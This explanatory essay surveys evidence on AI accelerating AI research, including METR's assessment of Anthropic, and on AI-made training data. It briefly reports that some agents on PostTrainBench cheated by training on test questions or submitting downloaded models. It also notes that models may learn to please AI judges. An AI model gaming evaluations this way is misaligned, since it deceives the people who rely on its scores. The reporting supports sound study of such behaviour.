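A slower feedback loop is already running through revenue. Cunningham and colleagues point out that better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. This loop works even when people do all the research, but it can't respond quickly because companies have to order computing capacity far ahead.

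## How much has AI already sped up AI research?

AI has probably helped Anthropic improve its models about twice as fast as before, at least on tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, made this judgment after eleven weeks of work at the company in 2026, but the public can check only part of the evidence. Estimates of uplift, the factor by which AI assistance raises a worker's or an organisation's output, are much higher for individual employees. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff thought on average that AI made them about twelve times as productive. But in a well-known experiment from early 2025, AI made programmers slower.

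### Trials and surveys of programmers

In that experiment, METR had 16 experienced open-source programmers do tasks from their own projects, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, yet believed it had made them faster.

The result is a poor guide to today's tools. Anthropic, citing METR's benchmark, says the length of software tasks that a Claude model could complete half the time rose from about an hour and a half in early 2025 to 12 hours a year later. The gap between what the programmers believed and what METR measured still matters because much of the later evidence comes from asking people how much AI helps them.

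METR had trouble running a follow-up to the trial. Bowley (2026) explains in *METR’s developer productivity research* that developers now rely on AI so heavily that they won't join a comparison group that has to work without it. If the developers who gain most from AI are the most likely to refuse, the trial will underestimate its benefit. Time per task is also harder to interpret when one person supervises several agents at once. METR believes AI's benefit to programmers is growing, but this kind of trial can no longer measure it reliably.

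In a larger survey, METR (2026) asked technical workers how much more value they produced around March 2026 because they had AI tools. The answers are still self-reported, but value is a better thing to ask about than speed. A programmer who finishes ten minor chores in a day instead of one is much faster, but the chores may not be worth much.

Outside estimates from early 2026 were modest. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, estimated that AI sped up research engineering by a factor of about 1.4 at the start of the year, and by about 1.6 at OpenAI and Anthropic when it was written.

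### What Anthropic's own figures measure

In June 2026, Anthropic published figures on how its staff use Claude. Most of them rose steeply within about a year.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 1 | 8 times as much, second quarter of 2026 |
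| Staff estimate of their own output, compared with having no AI | No figure given | 4 times as much, March 2026 |
| Open-ended coding sessions that succeeded | About 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 |
| Speed-up of a small training program | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times, April 2026 |
| Claude's next research step judged better than the researcher's | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |

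The first figure counts lines added to Anthropic's main codebase, so it shows who wrote the code but not who decided what to build or how long the work took. If engineers spent as much time on instructions and review as they used to spend on programming, Claude could write all the code without anyone getting more done.

The eightfold increase is closer to a measure of output, but Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Two programs can do the same job with very different numbers of lines. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But the company had been willing to go without these fixes, so they were probably worth less than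 four years of an engineer's most important work.

Thomas Kwa of METR argues that the eightfold rise in code still implies an uplift of more than 2 for individual researchers. If programming used to take half of an engineer's time and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant programming could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise suggests that engineers can use extra code without a proportional increase in other work. In a standard economic model where code and other work matter equally, output is proportional to the square root of each, so eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. One objection is that people may use the extra code to test many more ideas without finding many more good ones. Some of Kwa's colleagues also reject his assumptions.

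The fourfold estimate is the median answer from 130 research staff. Anthropic expects that the true uplift was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that people misjudge it. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey, in the company's February risk report, for having too few respondents and answer options that were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls the evidence on how much Mythos had sped up AI research extremely limited.

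The training-code test doesn't rely on self-reports. Claude gets a program that trains a small model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Claude's 52-fold speed-up shows a large lead over people on this task, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting program is, and engineers have already optimised the code for real training runs. Anthropic also set the goal and the measure of success in advance, whereas in most research people have to work these out for themselves.

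For the test of research choices, Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Claude saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. The 64% therefore compares Claude only with researchers who had chosen poorly. In another 127 moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Each percentage has a margin of error of 7 to 9 points, so the rise from 51% to 64% is fairly weak evidence of improvement.

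Claude has completed at least one project with much less direction. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weaker model's own performance and the stronger model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

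### The Epoch Capabilities Index

None of these figures measures whether better models arrive sooner. To measure that, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

A simple average of benchmark scores would be misleading, because models soon get nearly everything right on an easy test. Epoch AI's index instead gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and assumes that the model's score on the benchmark will be about

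1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>),

where *a* describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models link their tests.

With *a* = 1, for example, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit better scores 73%, and a model four units better scores 98%. Another unit then adds only about one percentage point. On this benchmark alone, progress would seem to have stopped, but a harder one would still show it. (The published index uses a different scale, so its points are not these units.)

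A point on the index has no natural meaning, but five points have roughly corresponded to a doubling of the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes an estimate by Anthropic that its models gained 15.5 points a year before the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and 28.8 a year from then on. If Naam's rule held, task length would have doubled about every four months at the old pace and every two months at the new one.

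The result depends a lot on where the new trend is assumed to begin. Moving the start to the next major model, Opus 4.6, raised the acceleration from 1.86-fold to 4.28-fold, because the new trend then consisted mostly of the jump to Mythos Preview.

AI progress had sped up across the industry even before AI agents could help much with research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, including its index. The cause seemed to be reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. They brought a one-off jump in ability, then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

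### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study of an AI company's research so far. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, as well as data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free in the analysis.

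Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic refused a few requests for data, and that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models.

Anthropic was also allowed to remove non-public information from the published version, and it cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, according to KSL, an American news outlet. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's conclusions depended on them. Much of the removed evidence was ambiguous even to the people who saw it, and METR warned that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

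Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. The main public evidence is that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had previously published an estimate of 1.7, and METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

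The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the 1.4 figure would be misleading.

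The philosopher Toby Ord also estimated about 1.4, using a different method. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports Ord's argument that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Without that jump, the remaining progress looks less impressive. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores were only the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. The newer unreleased models also make a lasting change more plausible than a single jump.

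METR lists other reasons its estimate could be wrong. It may be too high because AECI focuses on tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It may be too low if automating more research tasks is already speeding up progress further. Some acceleration seems likely from the public evidence alone, but without METR's private evidence there is little reason to prefer 1.9 to 1.4.

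### Is AI the cause?

METR is confident that training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute has kept growing, but that growth would have had to speed up to explain a faster pace.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If progress is twice as fast as before, this means it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR stresses that this share is very uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

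Interviews support a large role for AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now they try far more of them. Another, however, thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The timing also supports a role for AI, since progress sped up around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Rodriguez argues that a hiring spree or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it has lasted.

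*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so Anthropic may just have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, although AI agents in 2024 were too weak to have caused it, so the fact that an acceleration lasts is not good evidence that AI assistance caused it.

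METR's view and this explanation could both be partly right if reinforcement learning started the acceleration and AI assistance has since become the main cause. Most of METR's reasons for its view are redacted. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding on training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can also spend more on staff, experiments and data.

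### Did METR find a bottleneck?

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this finding. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

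METR did not find a shortage severe enough to prevent further gains within a year, but an input can limit the pace of progress without stopping it. If Anthropic had twice as many chips for experiments, it might well improve its models faster, and nothing METR published suggests otherwise. Whether the speed-up could sustain itself beyond a year depends on how quickly research gets harder.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. The company's public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, but METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. According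 to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold.

### Why a doubled pace could mean a tenfold uplift

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up individual researchers far more than that. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

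Effective compute is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. If each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, and total growth doubles from two units to four while training compute still contributes one, algorithmic efficiency must contribute three and so improve three times as fast as before. If efficiency used to contribute two units out of three, it would have to contribute five out of six, which is 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

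Developing better algorithms also requires experiments. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, progress rises with the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore estimates that the uplift is now around 10.

That is close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's employees report, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks. The employees answered informal Slack polls with emoji reactions, and METR treats the answers as very weak evidence. Their average had doubled within a few months, from about 6 with an earlier model. Cotra's result also depends heavily on how much experiments are assumed to matter relative to labour. Before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find, improving algorithms 2.5 times as fast takes about 6 times as much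 labour if labour and experiments matter equally. It takes less than 4 times as much if labour has a weight of 70%, and about 21 times as much if labour has a weight of 30%.

The calculation does explain how people can feel ten times as productive at a company whose progress has only doubled. AI may let a researcher set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day, but the experiment still has to wait for chips and then run.

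### Useful assistants, unreliable researchers

Agents do much worse at open-ended research when they work alone. Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran "shadow evaluations" in which agents wrote papers on two open-ended research questions, and reviewers rejected the papers. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but the test covers skills that benchmarks tend to leave out, such as deciding what would be an interesting answer and whether the evidence is good enough.

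Data from inside AI companies also show a large gap between benchmarks and ordinary work. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap is because METR's benchmark measures tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer, and someone who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Real tasks are also messier than test questions. METR's *Notes* reports that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark.

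Such agents can still speed up research a great deal. Suppose a piece of work has ten steps that each take a researcher 15 minutes, and an agent gets each step right 80% of the time. If every step has to be right, the agent working alone succeeds only about 11% of the time (0.8<sup>10</sup>). But if a researcher spends three minutes per step instructing the agent and checking its work, and redoes the failed steps by hand, each step takes an average of 3 + 0.2 × 15 = 6 minutes of the researcher's time. The work then gets done 2.5 times as fast as it would without the agent.

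This works only if the researcher can recognise a failure quickly. A wrong calculation may show up within minutes, but a poorly chosen research question may look fine until the paper is finished. So AI can quickly raise scores on well-specified tasks and speed up the work of the people who build it, while the papers it writes itself remain poor.

Counting discoveries can check both benchmarks and self-reports. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR searched public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had raised the rate of discovery. A discovery requires someone to choose a good question, answer it and check the answer, so its timing reflects the slow steps that a benchmark skips. But public records miss many of the algorithms that matter most for AI progress, because companies keep them secret.

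Benchmarks can also understate what AI contributes. According to Rodriguez, METR points out that AI's scores on mathematics tests are improving hardly any faster than before, even though AI has begun to solve Millennium Prize Problems, which mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

People still direct most of the work at Anthropic. METR understands that AI can't yet make very significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, though employees described early signs of such contributions. By Anthropic's count, at the beginning of 2026 Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish, and by August it did about a quarter under human supervision.

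## Could AI clean and create its own training data?

AI agents can already write data filters, test them and build practice tasks with little help. They are worse at learning from failed attempts, setting the right difficulty, and correcting data when they have no right answer to check against. How much these weaknesses would hold back self-improving AI depends mainly on how much human-made data future systems will still need.

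### Repairing tables

Data scientists spend much of their cleaning time correcting wrong entries in tables. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning or Recalling?*, tested eight language models on damaged tables about hospitals, films and beers. Some entries in the film table gave a range of years instead of the year of release. DeepSeek-V4-Pro corrected 91% of these. When the researchers replaced the names with invented ones but left the year ranges unchanged, it corrected only 18%, so it had apparently relied on what it remembered about the films. Always choosing the middle year would have been right in 167 of 190 cases, though nothing in the instructions pointed to that rule.

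What a model has memorized can also lead it to introduce errors. When well-known films in a table were deliberately credited to different directors, the commercial models changed 68% to 100% of these entries back to the real director. Telling them to rely on the table reduced this to between 0% and 40%. A company's private records are full of facts that a model can't have memorized, so its scores on famous films are weak evidence of how well it would clean those records.

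Fadlallah (2026), in *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference*, added errors to financial, clinical and environmental data and asked AI systems to find them without a clean copy for comparison. An ordinary program with fixed checks scored 0.561, where 1 means finding every error with no false alarms. The best set-up with a language model scored 0.421. It made no harmful changes, but it didn't directly repair anything either. *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that cleaning agents lack effective safeguards against invented repairs and errors that build up from step to step.

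These results matter more to a bank analyst than to an AI laboratory. Laboratories mostly discard bad text instead of correcting it, and a filter can be useful even if it makes many mistakes.

### Choosing what to train on

Agents do better at choosing text for a language model, because a short training run shows whether the choice worked. In *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote programs to pick 2.6% of 553 million web documents. After each proposal, software trained four small models on a sample of the chosen documents and reported their scores. Each run took about ten minutes on one chip, so 200 proposals used around 130 chip-hours, which would cost less than $300 at $2 per chip-hour.

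The agents' recipes beat three human-designed methods on models with 125 million to 897 million parameters, but they barely beat random selection. At the smallest size, the error was 0.9475 bits per byte for the best agent recipe, 0.9484 for random selection and 0.9550 for the best human-designed method. The human-designed methods probably did worse than random selection because people had already filtered the collection carefully. At 1.3 billion parameters, the agents' advantage over random selection disappeared.

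In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) had coding agents choose 10,000 of 665,000 examples for training a model that answers questions about images. The model scored 28.8 without this training and 37.1 with all the examples. Random selection gave an average of 31.9, the best published method gave 33.6, and the best agent gave 33.7. The agents were also reliable, with fewer than ten unexplained crashes in more than 500 attempts.

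However, they mostly made small changes to whatever had worked before, such as using a little more data from one source. Only 27% of the best agent's attempts used a new kind of method, and giving it a list of ideas or research papers didn't improve its best score. When Kang and colleagues required every attempt to adapt a published method, the share using a new kind of method rose to 67% and the best score rose from 34.0 to 34.9. That was higher than the scores of two published methods that used ten times as many examples. The average score rose only from 33.7 to 34.0, because many of the bolder attempts failed.

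Agents also have trouble learning from their results. In *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), four agents created training data for a fixed model on six benchmarks. One raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 12% to 46%. A later attempt beat the first in 14 of the 24 searches. But of the 23 searches that continued after reaching their best score, 18 ended with a worse attempt. Agents can keep their best version, so the extra attempts mainly waste time and compute.

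These experiments show AI improving a weaker model, which is easier than improving itself. In *RSIBench-Data*, Claude Opus 4.8 generated the worked solutions used to train a much less capable model. The paper also reports one trial in which an agent based on Kimi K2.6 tried to improve Kimi K2.6. The trained model's score rose from 8% to 22% over the attempts, still below the original model's 33%. The version that scored 22% had trained on a single short example and so was almost identical to the original. Chance or a fault in the set-up may explain part of the shortfall.

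### Writing practice tasks

Agents do less well at creating RL environments. In *AutoDataBench*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five agents to write new tasks modelled on 24 existing ones in programming, science and office work. Each task had to be valid and new, and the model to be trained had to solve it between one and four times in six attempts. A model learns nothing from a task it always solves, and if it never solves the task, there is no success to reward.

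With 45 minutes per task, no agent scored above 20 out of 100. Between 75% and 85% of the tasks were too easy or too hard. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got the difficulty right most often, but seven of its twelve tasks of suitable difficulty failed other checks. The easiest way to match the original's difficulty is to nearly copy it, but the rules forbade copies.

The agent has to try out a draft task on the model to be trained and then revise it, because thinking harder about the task doesn't reveal how difficult that model will find it. This takes time. When Luo and colleagues gave the highest-scoring agent 180 minutes, its score rose from 18 to 54. In the 45-minute tests, each usable task cost between $5 and $28, not counting the trial attempts by the model to be trained. An expert paid $100 an hour would have to finish a task in about 17 minutes to match the cost of even the most expensive agent.

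Simpler environments can be cheaper. *AutoEnv* (2025) describes a system that makes them for about $4 each, though people reviewed and modified 25 of the 100 designs in its evaluation.

Software can also reject tasks that don't work. The system in *Envs-FORGE* (2026) keeps a generated environment only if the reference solution passes the environment's tests. *AutoGym* (2026) plans the valid solutions first, because earlier systems typically wrote the task before confirming that it had a checkable solution. But if an AI misunderstands what good work looks like, it can make the same mistake in both the solution and the tests, and the environment will pass.

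### Doing the whole job

*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests AI agents on data work and training together. An agent gets a small base model, one H100 chip and ten hours to make the model as good as possible at one benchmark. The agent has to find or create the training data itself. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results for the base model Qwen3-4B, which scores 4.5% on average before the agents start.

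| Test | Agent using GPT-5.6 Sol | Agent using Opus 4.8 | Qwen's own post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 93.5% | 47.0% | 84.0% |
| School mathematics | 75.0% | 51.5% | 82.2% |
| Short programs | 56.1% | 29.0% | 70.1% |
| Science questions | 30.5% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| Health advice | 27.5% | 32.6% | 29.6% |
| Competition mathematics | 15.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Creative writing | 13.6% | 37.2% | 49.2% |
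| Weighted average | 36.5% | 30.8% | 44.8% |

The comparison favors the agents in one way, because they prepare a model for a single test while Qwen's version has to handle many kinds of tasks. But Qwen's developers presumably had far more than the agents' ten hours and one chip.

Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by submitting a finished model they had downloaded. People therefore have to check how an agent got its score.

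Agents seem to have little trouble with the individual steps. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) analysed 1,338 runs and found that agents reliably completed the process, from preparing data to submitting a model. It concludes that something other than execution limits them. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that agents rarely change their approach.

Training on records of past projects may help with this. In *RSI-Prime*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-5.3 on 350 records of successful training projects, after GLM-5.3 itself had judged which decisions in them were good enough to learn from. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 36.6 to 48.2. People still chose the goals, the quality rules and the threshold for success, but the experiment shows that a model can help select data that make it better at training other models.

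### Synthetic data

Synthetic data are text or tasks that an AI model produces for training. Developers increasingly need them because the supply of human writing is limited. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, and expected the largest training runs to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032.

Synthetic data work best when software can check the answers. A model that solves a hard mathematics problem in 10% of its attempts has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. If the software keeps only the correct solutions, the next model can learn from data that are better than the first model's typical work.

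Training a model on its own checked answers works much less well for harder problems if the checker is imperfect. Suppose the checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. If the model is right 10% of the time, about 69% of the accepted answers will be correct. If it is right only 1% of the time, about 17% will be, so harder problems need a more accurate checker.

*LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) lists data-processing steps that agents designed themselves. For mathematics, they turned wrong answers into worked solutions with a definite numerical result. For programming, they rewrote faulty code until it passed the tests. For health questions, they rewrote poor answers to be complete, safe and honest about uncertainty. No program can test for those qualities, so a person or, more often, another AI model has to judge them.

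An AI judge can still work, but the model in training may learn to give answers the judge scores highly instead of answers that help a patient. Ease of checking is also not the only factor in how well agents train models. In the PostTrainBench results above, both agents fell far short of Qwen's version in competition mathematics, where answers are easy to check, while the agent using Opus 4.8 did slightly better than Qwen's version in health advice.

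### Model collapse

Training repeatedly on unchecked AI output can ruin a model. In a 2024 Nature paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on encyclopedia text, trained a second on text from the first, and so on. Later models lost the rarer features of the original text and eventually produced nonsense. The researchers called this model collapse. It happens because each model reproduces its training data with slight errors, which the next model then learns. Keeping 10% of the original text in each round greatly reduced the damage.

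Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected the same year that developers add synthetic text to human text instead of replacing it. They compared the two in a simple statistical model. If each generation learns only from the one before, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as large after ten. If all the earlier data stay in the mix, the *n*th generation adds only 1/*n*<sup>2</sup> as much error as the first. The total after ten generations is then about 1.55 times the original error, and it never exceeds

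1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = *π*<sup>2</sup>/6 ≈ 1.64 times.

Experiments with small language models showed the same contrast.

Synthetic text can be less useful than human text even when a developer prevents collapse. Later in 2024, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed mathematically that even a small fixed share of flawed synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Other work found that using a good enough checker to discard bad examples avoids the problem. According to Forethought's September 2026 essay on data bottlenecks, purely synthetic data still often do worse than mixtures with some human data. So a developer can avoid model collapse by keeping its human text and checking what it adds, but collapse is a real danger where nobody can check the additions.

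### Davidson's argument

Tom Davidson, who wrote that essay, expects a shortage of data to slow a software intelligence explosion but not to stop it from accelerating. He distinguishes three possible shortages. A developer may need more of the kind of data it already has, better examples of the same skills, or examples of skills that its data don't cover.

Davidson doesn't think the quantity of data will matter much, because software progress reduces the need for data as well as compute, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. But this answer is incomplete, because much of past software progress probably came from better data. A developer that needs fewer tokens because they are of higher quality still has to obtain them.

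Davidson first concedes that data quality gets harder to improve beyond the level of the best human examples. So far, developers have improved their data by finding good human work, filtering out the rest and paying experts for more. Above that level there is nothing better to collect, so AI would have to create better examples itself, perhaps by thinking for a long time about each one. Davidson thinks this is possible, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it. He adds that data in some fields are already close to the human limit, and if software progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect may be small.

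Davidson also concedes a problem with coverage, which he calls the paradigm tax. Today's models can work with the transformer design because they were trained on millions of articles, discussions and programs that use it, not just the original paper. If AI systems invented a replacement, no such material would exist, and they might be worse at working with their own invention than with the old design. They could write explanations and examples to train the next model, but today's models need many varied examples to learn something well.

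Davidson guesses that the two problems together would less than double the length of a software intelligence explosion. He is more worried about the period before it starts. Reinforcement learning on one kind of research task may not improve a model much at others, so developers might have to build data separately for most parts of AI research, which could significantly delay full automation. METR saw no sign at Anthropic that data would prevent further progress within a year, but had little confidence in that finding.

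### Would a handicap leave the acceleration intact?

Davidson argues that losing human data makes every step harder by roughly the same amount, so if each step would otherwise take less time than the last, it still will. The equation from the earlier section on self-improvement shows when this is true. Suppose the returns to research are 2 and the first doubling of efficiency would take 30 days without any data problem.

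| Effect of the data problem | First five doublings, in days | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30, 21, 15, 11, 7.5 | 84 days |
| Every doubling takes 50% longer | 45, 32, 23, 16, 11 | 126 days |
| The first takes 50% longer, and this factor of 1.5 is multiplied by 1.5 at each further doubling | 45, 48, 51, 54, 57 | 254 days |

As Davidson says, a fixed handicap delays everything but leaves the acceleration intact, though a growing one can turn acceleration into a slowdown. In this example, the handicap would have to grow by more than 41% with each doubling. If the returns to research were only 1.1, growth of about 7% would be enough. So Davidson's conclusion is fairly safe if self-improvement would otherwise accelerate strongly, but fragile if it would barely accelerate.

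The handicap might well grow, because each new technique would take AI further from anything people have written about, and checking its work may get harder as the work improves. But it could also shrink. Davidson expects that models will eventually be able to learn a new technique from a short description, which would remove the paradigm tax.

Forecasters estimate the returns to research from past progress, some of which came from collecting human data. In the small-scale experiment that combined old and new data with old and new model recipes, better data produced about 3.6 doublings of efficiency and better recipes about 1.9. If the data gains stopped entirely and the same research effort produced only the 1.9 doublings from recipes, the returns to research would fall by almost two-thirds. An estimate of 2 would become about 0.7, and progress would slow.

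That is an extreme case. AI can produce some better data, and researchers who couldn't improve the data would work on something else. But Davidson makes the same kind of adjustment for compute. He says the estimate of the returns to research should be halved if software progress would have been half as fast without larger training runs. The loss of human data might call for a similar correction or only make each step longer, depending on how much of the past gains AI could reproduce without people.

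### The case for a longer delay

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubts that AI could reproduce enough of the skills used in AI research. He told Transformer that people learn many of these skills, such as choosing promising experiments and coordinating dozens of projects, only by experience. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has done yet, so even an AI that learned more from each example would have no examples to learn it from.

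Reed imagines recording every employee of TSMC, the company that makes most advanced AI chips, while they explain their work. Gathering enough material would take months, the first attempt to use it would probably fail, and many such delays could add several years. This example is more relevant to automating chip production than to a software intelligence explosion, because AI developers have much better access to their own research than to TSMC's work. Their computers also record more of that research as agents do more of it. *RSI-Prime* shows that such records can be useful for training, but records of what agents did may lack the judgment of the best human researchers.

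Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds RL environments for several leading AI companies. One project trains models to resist prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Designing the tasks takes people who are very good at such attacks, and few are available to hire. McIntyre says the same is true in many other fields, and that companies that go too fast will "just produce slop". He has a commercial interest in the value of human experts, but Luo and colleagues' results also suggest that making good tasks quickly is hard.

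Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, expects models to need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories" in every field, meaning step-by-step records of experts at work. If he is right, AI could become excellent at research and still have to learn accounting, nursing and plumbing one after another. That would limit its use across the economy more than its ability to improve itself.

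The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in four hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but it took decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone. AI research is somewhere in between. A failed experiment rarely hurts anyone, so agents can try again at once, but each large experiment takes much longer than a game of chess.

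### Do ways of learning transfer?

Davidson replies that critics confuse a trained network with the method that trained it. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but AlphaZero's learning method mastered both games. The transformer was designed for text and also works for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped the human brain for hunting and gathering, and people now use it for physics. Davidson thinks that if AI researchers working on digital tasks found a much better learning method, it would probably work for other jobs too.

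The examples support part of this, since they show that a method can work in a new field, but they don't show that it will need little data there. AlphaZero had to play millions of games to learn Go, and transformers needed huge collections of images as well as text. Only the human brain clearly learns new subjects from little data.

This ability is called sample efficiency, and people have far more of it than AI models do. A child hears very roughly 100 million words by the early teens, while Olmo's training mix contains about 4.5 trillion, about 45,000 times as many. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, far less than Waymo's cars needed. The gap shows that much better learning is possible, but not that AI researchers would quickly find a way to achieve it. Davidson himself says it is unclear how much training has improved in sample efficiency so far.

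Models can already learn more efficiently from material in their input than from training that changes their parameters, though they can't yet build up deep skills this way. Davidson expects this kind of learning to improve a lot. If AI could learn a job from about as much experience as a person needs, developers could collect that experience fairly quickly. A thousand people recording their work for four months would provide over 300 years of experience. Companies might refuse to share such recordings with an AI developer, because their know-how sets them apart from competitors.

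Experiments could settle some of this disagreement. Davidson suggests developing a learning method on mathematics and programming, then testing it on unfamiliar software and games. The results would support him if the method also needed fewer examples there, and would favor Patel's view if every new field still took thousands of expert demonstrations.

Researchers could measure the paradigm tax by inventing a programming language and giving models only a short manual for it. The difference between the models' scores in that language and in a familiar one would show how much they depend on having a lot of earlier writing to learn from. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show whether that dependence is shrinking.

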